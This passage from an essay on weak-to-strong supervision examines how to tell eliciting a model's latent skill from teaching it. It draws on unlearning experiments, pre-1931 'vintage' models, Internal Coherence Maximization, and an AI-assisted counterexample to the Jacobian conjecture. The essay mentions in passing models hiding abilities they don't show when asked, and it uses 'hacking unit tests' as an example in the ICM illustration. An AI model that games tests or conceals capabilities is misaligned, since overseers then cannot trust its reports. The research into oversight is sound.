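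Awano and Suzuki also study a student between the two extremes. Their strong model has learned from pretraining which *subspace* contains the right direction, but not the direction itself. A subspace is a smaller set of dimensions within the full d, here s of them. The procedure has three steps:

1. The strong model generates inputs, nearly all of which lie in the relevant subspace.
2. The weak model, which specializes in the task, scores them.
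3. The strong model adjusts its directions in response to those scores, after a mathematical transformation that makes the signal easier to detect.

They prove that this takes roughly s^(3/2) examples, regardless of d. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without knowledge of the subspace, any method would need at least about d examples, or 10,000. The student also keeps its other abilities, provided pretraining gave enough of the network to them. Standard finetuning, by contrast, can erase abilities that resemble the target.

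This falls somewhere between elicitation and teaching, although Awano and Suzuki call it eliciting latent knowledge. Pretraining had narrowed the student's search to a subspace, and the student used the labels to find the right direction within it. The subspace's dimension, s, shows how much was left to learn: with s = 1 the student already has the direction, and with s = d pretraining has given it no information about the direction. The supervisor's errors also limit the accuracy that the theorem guarantees. The theorem therefore shows that the student can learn the task with little further training, but not that it outperforms its supervisor.

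### Between too little and too much

A test of elicitation needs a student that has something to contribute but still needs its supervisor. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which both contribute. The goal was to get GPT-3.5 to answer questions in a pirate's voice, using the weaker Falcon 7B as the supervisor. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B answered in a pirate's voice but wrongly named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

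GPT-3.5 knew about films but didn't talk like a pirate unless prompted. When the researchers put some answers from Falcon 7B, a weaker model, in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the question again, GPT-3.5 named Paul Newman in a pirate's voice. It took the style from those answers and the name from its own knowledge. If an experimenter had first erased GPT-3.5's knowledge of films, neither model could have supplied the right name.

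In the mathematical version, the strong model is a weighted mixture of components, such as different personas. The researchers assume that the target behavior is a mixture of the same components, so the weak labels only have to show how to change the weights. They argue that the problem is intractable without some assumption about how the target relates to what the strong model already contains. The components are also mutually perpendicular, so if an experimenter deleted the one the task needs, no mixture of the others could replace it.

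Some of the same researchers turned this into a pair of conditions in a later paper. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, building on earlier work by Wu and Sahai, require that:

- with enough data, the weak labels and the strong model's own knowledge together lead to the right answers;
- neither the weak labels nor the strong model's knowledge would lead there alone.

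The conditions set lower and upper limits on how much an experimenter can remove from the student. If the experimenter removes too little, the student can do the task without any labels, so the supervisor is unnecessary and the second condition fails. The first condition fails if the experimenter removes so much that even the combination isn't enough.

An experimenter could check this roughly by comparing three scores. In the invented numbers below, the supervisor scores 60%, and the "control" is a similar model that never had the skill.

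| Amount removed | Student without labels | Control trained on weak labels | Student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 85% | 58% | 85% |
| Within the range | 55% | 58% | 75% |
| Too much | 50% | 58% | 58% |

In the middle row, the student trained on weak labels does much better than either comparison, so both the labels and its own knowledge must have contributed. The control should be able to read the questions, because a blank network would fail almost any language test. The student's contribution would then look important even if it were only a knowledge of English.

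These comparisons are approximate because the formal conditions describe what happens with unlimited data. A poor score in the middle row could also be due to the method. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in their framework, finetuning on weak labels never fully reaches the target, however much data there is. Having the strong model rewrite the weak labels, which worked on the pirate question, doesn't fully reach it either. They describe an idealized procedure that would reach it but may be impractical for real models.

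### Measuring how much the labels taught

The control also suggests measuring how much training the student needs, which is a more direct way to tell elicitation from teaching. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* does this by limiting how many of a model's parameters can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully finetuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands or tens of thousands, still a minute fraction of the parameters in a modern language model. That few parameters can hardly store a complicated new skill, so most of the skill was probably already in the pretrained model.

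Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information that a model absorbs from its labels. As the model meets each new example, they record how surprised it is by the correct label: the less probable it considered that label, the more bits the label costs. The model then trains on the example and moves to the next. At the end, they subtract what the same number of labels would cost the finished model:

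EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ\*)

EDL stands for excess description length. The term ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's loss on label yᵢ just before training on that label, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ\*) is the finished model's average loss per label on new examples.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and both finish at 0.2 bits. The first drops to 0.2 bits after ten examples, so its total loss is 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.2 = 208 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits leaves an EDL of 8 bits. The second improves steadily throughout training, so its loss averages 0.6 bits per label, or 600 bits in total, and its EDL is 400 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed 50 times as much information.

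A low EDL could also mean that the model learned very little, so it has to be compared with the model's improvement. Donoway and colleagues associate elicitation with an EDL that is small relative to the improvement, and with an EDL per example that falls steadily as the dataset grows. With teaching, the EDL per example may rise at first, because the model needs examples of many parts of the task before it can handle new questions. Randomly shuffling the labels brings EDL close to zero, which confirms that EDL reflects patterns that carry over to new examples and not just the effort of training.

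*Bits That Count* also reports an experiment that is close to the reverse of removing a skill. The researchers taught the model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in the usual symbols, before a task that would otherwise have required teaching. The task then behaved like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The paper reports similar patterns for reading comprehension, science questions and multistep reasoning, and in some cases a single example was enough to elicit much of a model's ability.

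Experimenters can use this to check a removal. They can measure EDL while the ceiling model trains on correct labels, then compare the result with the EDL of a model known to have the skill and of another known to lack it. If the ceiling model needs about as much information as the one that lacks the skill, its high score came from teaching.

EDL is harder to interpret when a student trains on weak labels. If the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, learning that pattern helps the student predict the labels, which raises its EDL even though it has learned no more of the task. EDL also depends on the training procedure, so comparisons have to use the same one. And EDL doesn't measure how a model makes its predictions, so a student that needs few bits might have the skill or might have found a shortcut.

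As another check, an experimenter could run a linear probe for the concept after a removal, before using any weak labels. Yao and colleagues found that, across Pythia's checkpoints, the success of weak-to-strong training on a harmlessness dataset closely followed how well such a probe could read the concept from the model (R² of about 0.90). But probes can miss abilities, so a poor result wouldn't prove that the skill was gone.

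### Removing a combination and keeping its parts

An experimenter could remove a composite skill but keep its components. For example, a student might lose long multiplication but keep addition and the times table. It couldn't do the task at first, but it would have most of what it needed to learn it, much like the student in Awano and Suzuki's model that knows the subspace but not the direction.

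In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 300 million parameters on English text and all four basic arithmetic operations. They trained a second model in the same way, but replaced the multiplication and division with more English text. They then trained a copy of the first model to imitate the second model's outputs, until the copy and the second model behaved almost identically.

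When trained on multiplication and division, the copy of the first model learned them quickly, while the model that had never been taught them learned much more slowly. A blank network trained to imitate the second model was also slow. So a skill can disappear from a model's behavior but still be elicited, and fast relearning shows that it remains.

Ordinary unlearning hid the skill in the same way. One method reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. A little training restored multiplication and division. When Lee and colleagues trained a blank network to imitate the unlearned model, the new network learned these operations much more slowly.

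The experiment is less informative about composite skills than it seems. Multiplication used only whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives 400 possible pairs, and division was similar. The half-million training questions on these operations covered only about 800 different calculations, each appearing more than 600 times on average. The test questions used the same 800 calculations, with some changes of wording, so the model could have passed by memorizing the answers. Lee and colleagues may therefore have removed memorized answers rather than a skill.

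The model also had little chance to rebuild multiplication from addition. It had practiced adding only numbers up to 50, so its largest practice sum was 100, and repeated addition would soon have gone past that. Working out 12 × 15 this way, for example, means counting up to 180. All the labels in the relearning stage were correct, so the experiment didn't test weak supervision.

A better version would use four-digit numbers and let the student write out its steps. The experimenter would give the same weak labels to three students: one that could still do long multiplication, one that had only the component skills (multiplying single digits and adding long numbers), and one that had none of these skills. If the student with the component skills needed far less information than the one with none, and beat the supervisor by a clear margin, that would show that weak labels can get a student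 to combine existing skills in a new way.

Lee and colleagues also developed a method that could produce students between these cases. It shrinks an unlearned model's weights, mixes in random noise, and repairs the damage by training the model to imitate the undamaged version. More damage makes the lost skill slower to relearn, but the repair takes more computing. Experimenters could test a series of such students to see whether PGR falls gradually or collapses at some point, though heavy damage could also harm the components that the student was meant to keep.

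The value of such a test depends on whether a superhuman system will already have the complete skill its overseers need. If it does, a student that has to assemble the skill from parts faces a harder problem, and its low score would understate how well overseers could elicit the skill. But a system may understand both code and harm without ever having combined them to judge whether a program is safe. Its overseers' labels would then have to help it combine them, and a student with only the components would be the closer match.

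## Models trained only on text from before a chosen date

An experimenter can train a new model only on text written before anyone knew the answers, instead of trying to make an existing model unlearn them. A model limited to text from before 1931 is still trained on examples of how people of the time did algebra, argued court cases and explained chemical reactions. If someone gives it a question that nobody answered until 1950, it can't have stored the answer, so it has to work one out from the knowledge of that earlier period.

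A cutoff date withholds answers discovered later but keeps the human demonstrations of reasoning that the model learns from. Nobody has to search the training text for paraphrases of those answers, because a page written before an answer existed can't contain it.

Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed a demanding version of this test, in which a model trained on what people knew in 1911 would have to discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

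### Hiding the answer from a modern model

Training a model from scratch is expensive, but telling an existing model to answer as if it were 1911 doesn't reliably keep it from recognizing the question. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that a modern model's later knowledge still gets into its answers, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

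Disguising the question works better, but not for relativity. In an experiment from *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two candidate theories reinterpreted the evidence. With the real names in place, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers renamed everything, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. But on the pair that set relativity against Lorentz's older theory of the ether, it scored 100% in both conditions, because one of relativity's formulas is recognizable whatever the symbols are called.

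The researchers constructed two of the five cases as controls, so the model presumably hadn't read about them. Its accuracy on them also fell, from 83% to 25%, when the names were removed. Meaningful names must therefore help in some way besides triggering a memory, so disguising a case can deprive the model of more than a memorized answer.

### A 1930 model and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie-1930, a "vintage" model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the date because works published by the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States.

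They also trained a modern twin with the same architecture and amount of compute, but on web text. Talkie performed similarly to its twin on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Some of the questions were anachronistic, meaning that someone in 1930 couldn't have been expected to answer them, and dropping these roughly halved the gap.

This suggests that a cutoff can remove knowledge and leave much of the skill in place. About half of the measured gap came from questions about things talkie had no chance to read about, so a low score on those isn't evidence about its reasoning. The other half isn't a clean measure of skill either, because the twin may have memorized answers to many of the remaining questions. People in 1930 knew what plants need to grow, for example, but the modern web has many more school quizzes that ask about it.

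Transcription errors also widen the gap. Every document in talkie's training text began on paper, and the software that transcribed it made many errors. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The twin learned from text that was digital from the start, so some of its advantage comes from cleaner text rather than more recent text. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents. Training the twin on modern text with added transcription errors would make the comparison fairer.

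Old and modern models also differ in the style of language they have learned. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested this with HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. They kept only questions on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of them in the prose of the 1800s. The table gives accuracy in percent for their model TypewriterLM and four others. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on text from before 1900.

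| Model | Training text | Modern wording | Period wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | Before 1931 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Qwen's lead over talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2, so unfamiliar wording can evidently be mistaken for a missing skill. The comparison is rough because the last column covers fewer questions. The modern models also lost more than the old ones gained, so the rewriting may have made some questions harder for all the models.

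### Python without having seen a computer

Levine and colleagues also tested vintage models on writing Python, a skill that nobody had in 1930 because the language dates from 1991. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The models had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

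The vintage models improved slowly with size but did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code from the web. Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small edit of an example in the prompt. In one of these edits, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

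Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copied the example and made small random changes would sometimes find the right change within 100 attempts. The success rate on the first attempt would be better evidence.

In this test, the cutoff removes the answers, the demonstrations and nearly all of the skill. The training text still includes general material such as algebra, logic and ciphers, from which a much better reasoner might learn to program. For a model at talkie's level, the strong ceiling on HumanEval would probably be so low that the performance gap recovered would mean little.

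### Misdated text

Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but that is true only if no training document contains text newer than its labeled date. A library catalog can give the wrong date, and an old book can come with a modern introduction or footnotes. They filtered talkie's training text with a program that looked for phrases from after the cutoff, but it missed some. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three laws he signed, but misdated two. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

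Luo and colleagues found that this can happen when a catalog dates a periodical by the year it began. Their main source was a collection of digitized books from Harvard's library, whose catalog may date periodicals this way. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882, passed the 1913 cutoff even though it described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. An early version of the model also learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a later volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which started in 1789.

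To measure such leaks, they asked several models about 1,744 historical events from 1700 onward. The results below are for versions trained to follow instructions. An event counts as recalled if the model added a correct detail that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Events before cutoff recalled | Events after cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
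| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The leaks look small, partly because these models have poor recall even for events they were supposed to learn about. More capable models may reveal more of what leaked. The version of talkie without instruction training recalled only 0.3% of later events. Instruction training may have made talkie better at reporting what it had read, or it may have added later facts, since one modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged talkie's responses and another, Claude Opus 4.6, held practice conversations with it.

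Leaks make talkie look better relative to its twin and bad scans make it look worse, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. For any particular test, the average leak rate matters less than whether text relevant to that test leaked. Knowing about the United Nations won't help a model write Python, but one misdated physics textbook could reveal general relativity to it.

### The 1911 test

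*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes how Hassabis's test could work. The experimenter removes general relativity from the training text, gives the model earlier observations and some consistency requirements, and looks for principles like Einstein's. The paper cites Hla's project *Machina Mirabilis* as a recent attempt.

Besides GPT-1900, Hla trained a model on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1905. According to *GPT-1905*, Hla's description of the model, it has information about Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but none about special relativity or the photon. It would therefore have to discover special relativity before starting on Hassabis's problem, whereas a model with a 1911 cutoff could have learned the theory from its training text.

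Hla's models are probably too weak for either task. In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 scored 23.9% on the harder part of a multiple-choice test of grade-school science, about the same as guessing. If it failed to find relativity, that would show little about whether a capable model could. If the version trained to follow instructions succeeded, the result would also be suspect, because that training used responses written by a modern language model, which would have known about relativity.

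Judging the output is difficult too, because a judge who knows the theory can easily read it into a vague remark about gravity and acceleration. It would be better to ask for a number, such as how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, because general relativity predicts about twice the angle that Einstein published in 1911. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit would be a worse choice, because astronomers had measured it before 1911 and a model could simply recall it.

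It is also unclear whether general relativity could have been derived. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that observations were too scarce for Einstein to find the theory by looking for patterns in data, so he had to leap to new axioms before he could deduce their consequences. Zahavy thinks language models have no mechanism for such leaps. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, but that doesn't settle whether they can propose new laws of nature.

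If Zahavy is right about Einstein, a model could have all the reasoning skills of 1911 and still fail to arrive at general relativity. That would make the task a good test of scientific creativity, but it is a poor test of human oversight because it is a single question and includes no weaker supervisor whose labels the model might improve on.

### What else a cutoff removes

A cutoff removes later methods along with later answers. The training data for a model with a 1930 cutoff doesn't include Turing's 1936 paper on computation, so the model lacks the paper's ideas as well as its conclusions. If the model fails on a problem that someone solved in 1960, it may be missing a technique that the solver learned from a textbook.

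An early cutoff also removes most of the world's text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They planned a GPT-3-level model for the summer of 2026, but in September Yakura and colleagues still listed talkie among the largest date-limited models. Yakura and colleagues also point out that no available model differs from a date-limited one only in its cutoff. Even talkie's twin was trained on text that differs in quality, subjects and style.

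The cutoff isn't sharp, either, because people often write about events long after they happen. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model trained on text from before 1840 and measures how poorly it predicts accounts of different years. The prediction error began to rise before 1840, as "a ramp, not a step". Much of the training text about the period came from court chronicles, which stopped at 1820 because officials didn't compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856.

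The same delay would affect the 1911 test. Special relativity was only six years old, so few books would have explained it. A collection like TypewriterLM's would contain very little of the relevant research, because nearly 98% of it comes from one library's books and only 0.13% from a collection of scientific papers. Both sources are in English, while Einstein published in German. A model trained on such a collection would know much less about the physics of 1911 than a physicist of the time did.

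A subtler problem is that later generations decided which documents to keep. In *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026), Polay, Farr and Jack criticize talkie for relying on whatever was easy to obtain. Much writing was never printed, and much of what was printed hasn't been digitized, so the available text favors the views of a narrow elite. The three writers are concerned with whose writing survives, but scientific ideas may be filtered in a similar way. If libraries kept more copies of work that proved right, or digitized it first, the surviving text would contain hints about which ideas were correct, even though all of it dates from before the chosen date.

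It isn't yet known how strong this effect is for science. Libraries also hold many books that defend the ether, so the filter can't be very strict. Hindsight probably does more harm when an experimenter picks which observations to show the model. A prompt that mentions only Mercury's orbit and the fact that different weights fall at the same rate leaves out the thousands of facts that turned out not to matter.

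### A date-limited student

No published weak-to-strong experiment appears to have used a date-limited model as the student, although there are few obstacles to doing so. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing talkie* that both versions of talkie have an open license and that its modern twin can also be downloaded. The version without instruction training is the better choice for such an experiment because modern models haven't influenced it.

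School mathematics would be a suitable task, because the two models have similar numeracy and both were trained on many examples of people doing sums. The students would judge whether a worked solution is correct.

1. Collect problems that people first published after 1930 and that are now common on the web. The twin may have stored their answers, but talkie shouldn't have.
2. Write new problems of the same kind and difficulty, in wording that suits both periods. Neither model can have stored these answers.
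3. Train a small model on pre-1931 text, finetune it on correct judgments, and have it label both sets. A modern supervisor might pass on later knowledge through its labels.
4. Train talkie and the twin on these labels and calculate each one's PGR on both sets.

The twin may do better for reasons unrelated to stored answers, such as cleaner training text. Those advantages should show up on the new problems too, so the experimenter can subtract them:

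effect of stored answers = (twin's PGR − talkie's PGR on published problems) − (twin's PGR − talkie's PGR on new problems)

Suppose the twin's PGR is 70% on published problems and 55% on new ones, while talkie's is 45% on both. The twin leads by 25 percentage points on published problems and 10 on new ones, so the estimated effect of stored answers is 15 points. This assumes the twin's other advantages help it equally on both sets. Stored answers could also raise the twin's ceiling, which would lower its PGR, so the raw scores matter as well.

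That experiment would measure the effect of leaked answers but not the effect of demonstrations, because both students learned mathematics from people. A test using Python could in principle separate the two effects, because only the twin has seen people program. But that test would require a vintage model that can learn to program well enough to have a meaningful ceiling, and talkie can't yet.

An experimenter could also train a date-limited student on labels that contain real human mistakes. In 1930 most geologists in the English-speaking world rejected continental drift, the idea that the continents have moved, but later evidence confirmed it. The experimenter could use the majority opinion of 1930 on many such disputes as the weak labels and today's knowledge as the ground truth. The supervisors would then be people who made systematic errors, which is closer to the real problem than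 using a small model as the supervisor.

Some of those disputes would be unfair tests, because the decisive evidence came after 1930 and reasoning alone could not have replaced it. The experimenter would also have to include many ideas that the majority was right to reject. Otherwise a student could score well just by disagreeing with its supervisors.

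## Tasks on which models already do better than people

The designs so far all withhold something from the student. An experimenter could instead withhold nothing and choose tasks on which today's models already do better than people. People could then be the weak supervisors, with no small model standing in for them. Nobody can demonstrate a skill that nobody has, so the part of the model's ability that exceeds people's can't be a copy of any one person's work. It could still come from pooling many people's work, as with the chess networks that played better than the players in their training games.

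The experimenter needs a task that people often get wrong but that has recorded correct answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used one such task, guessing a blogger's gender from a writing sample, to test Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that labels examples without a supervisor. They regard ICM as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which researchers ignore the weak supervision.

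### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

ICM starts with a pretrained model and a set of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful than response B". It searches for the set of true-or-false labels for these claims that is most coherent according to the model.

Most of the score comes from *mutual predictability*. For each claim xᵢ, the method covers up the label yᵢ, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records how probable the model considers yᵢ:

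P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled claims in D)

This sum is high when a single concept that the model understands accounts for all the labels. But a set that labels every claim "true" would also be very predictable, so ICM adds a penalty for breaking *logical consistency*:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

where c is 1 if the two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The rules are simple. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right, and A can't be better than B if B is better than A. The full score is

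U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to speed up the search.

They illustrate the score with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

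The labels false, true, false, true contain no contradiction and fit one concept. The labels true, false, false, true also contain no contradiction, but they favor lying in one pair and honest work in the other, so they are hard to predict from one another. The labels true, false, true, false are harder to rule out because they also fit one concept, harmfulness. ICM rejects them only because the pretrained model already connects the word "harmless" with honesty.

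Nobody could score every possible labeling of thousands of claims, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give a few claims (usually eight) random labels and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
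4. If the score U has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen, so that the change Δ is negative, keep it anyway with probability exp(Δ/T).
5. Repeat from step 2.

The number T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. By the formula, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, but less than a 1% chance after 5,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. In a small trial on three datasets, the search took two to four rounds per claim.

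The researchers then finetuned Llama models on the resulting labels. The table compares these models' accuracy, in percent, with that of models trained on other labels. The reference labels are the correct answers, except on the third task, where they are ordinary crowdworkers' judgments.

| Task | ICM's labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
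| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Guessing the author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

To test whether these models would learn equally well from any labels that were mostly right, Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Models given those labels as examples did substantially worse. The errors in ICM's labels presumably hurt performance less because they fit the model's own understanding of the task.

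ICM's success depends on pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this kind amount to choosing labels with a short description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. Anything that leaked into pretraining could therefore help ICM a great deal.

Later studies have extended ICM to opinions and morals. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), ICM's labels worked about as well as human labels for predicting survey answers (71.7% against 71.2% on one dataset and 81.9% against 81.0% on another). *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports 71% to 75% accuracy on moral judgments, close to that of a model trained on human labels. But people supply the correct answers in both cases, so these tasks can't show that a model knows better than people do.

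### Guessing a blogger's gender

In the gender test, the model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the one more likely to be by the man. Wen and colleagues hired five native English speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing to do the same. The annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs and 53.8% on 48 training pairs. ICM scored about 80%, about the same as training on the correct answers.

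With 100 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the annotators' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The figure also seems to be the average annotator's accuracy rather than the group's, since no whole number of correct answers out of 48 gives 53.8%, but 129 correct out of 240 individual judgments does. If five people who are each right 60% of the time made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 68% of the time, still well short of 80%. A larger human sample would help, and researchers can get one. In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, thousands of people guessed the gender and age of Twitter users in an online game.

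The researchers also put the annotators' labels for the 48 training pairs in the model's prompt as examples, which makes this a small weak-to-strong experiment with human supervisors. The model did worse with these labels than with ICM. But the labels were barely more accurate than chance, so 48 of them contain almost no information, and the result is weak evidence of what better human supervision could achieve.

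Stored answers are a more serious concern. The corpus contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 bloggers, which researchers gathered from blogger.com in August 2004, according to Bar-Ilan University's download page, *The Blog Authorship Corpus*. Each blogger's posts are in one file, whose name includes the gender the blogger reported. The corpus has been public since 2006. A model trained on those files with their names, or on the original blogs with their profile pages, could have linked the posts to a gender.

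Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect Llama's pretraining data. They argue that contamination is unlikely, partly because the models scored little better than chance on the other three tasks when simply asked. I don't find this reassuring, because elicitation research assumes that a model can have an ability it doesn't show when asked directly, and it could also have memorized text without showing it. Their best evidence is that ICM also worked on Anthropic's private chat data, which wasn't in the model's pretraining text, but that is evidence about a different task. An experimenter could easily settle the question by collecting posts that new bloggers wrote after the model's training ended.

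Self-reported labels matter less. If some bloggers gave the wrong gender, even a perfect reader would lose points, but so would everyone else.

The task has one advantage over those in earlier sections, which is that people rarely write down guesses about the gender of an anonymous blogger. The model probably learned how writing relates to gender by predicting text in which the author's gender was clear from a name or a remark about a husband, so it had plenty of evidence from human writing but few examples of people doing the task. Its skill is latent in the sense that worried Burns and colleagues, and ICM could still elicit it.

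### Lacking information and lacking skill

The annotators could have been wrong because they lacked information or because they lacked skill. A supervisor *lacks information* to the extent that the available evidence doesn't settle the question, and *lacks skill* to the extent that a better judge could get more from the same evidence. The annotators missed 40% of the answers. A model reading the same posts got about half of those right, so at least that share of the errors came from a lack of skill, unless the model remembered who wrote the posts. The rest may come from a lack of information, because some posts don't contain enough evidence to identify the writer.

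The reviewers of a million-line program can see all the code, which determines what the program does, but they lack the skill to work it out. People who lack skill may all fall for the same misleading comment, and a student could learn their mistake as a rule. When people lack information instead, they tend to guess, and their errors scatter, so a student can easily average them out. A test whose supervisors mostly lack information may therefore make weak supervision look better than it is.

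Sometimes the model is the one that lacks information. Wen and colleagues designed a test that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. The model had to judge which poem was better without knowing about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

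The skill here is trivial, since any model can find the word "sun". A few labels from the person with the preference would probably have been enough. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to describe the task. But a description isn't always enough. Canavan and colleagues found that such methods often pick up the most salient concept even when the prompt names another.

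Human labels also did better on some harder material. When Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs of responses, the one trained on Anthropic's human labels was 66% accurate on the two hardest test sets, where most of the others were close to chance. A test that uses ICM alone leaves out whatever the overseers could contribute.

### Answers that nobody had

The blog posts leave some doubt about whether the models relied on memory. There is much less doubt when a model answers a question that no one had been able to answer. AI systems did this repeatedly in mathematics in 2026, including in one famous case where the whole answer fits in three lines.

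The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of n complex numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends different points to different places as long as they are close enough together. According to the conjecture, this holds however far apart the points are, and another polynomial map can undo the original. The one-variable case is easy to prove because a polynomial whose slope is never zero must be a straight line.

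On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample in three dimensions using the company's model Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes the map out in full. With x, y and z for the three variables, its three outputs are:

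(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture would imply that no two points share an output. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, xy = −3/2, so the first output is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

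The answer was hard to find, though it is easy to check. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have had degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, but the map's three polynomials in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao concludes that nobody was likely to find such a map by brute force.

Mathematicians soon found out why it works. Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could be L, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic. But if L and Q have no root in common, a small change to the cubic leaves no doubt about which factor was L. The multiplication is therefore reversible near any such pair but not overall. The space of pairs has too many dimensions, so Tao restricts it to a three-dimensional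 slice, which turns out to be ordinary three-dimensional space in other coordinates. Tao calls this last step a miracle and has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

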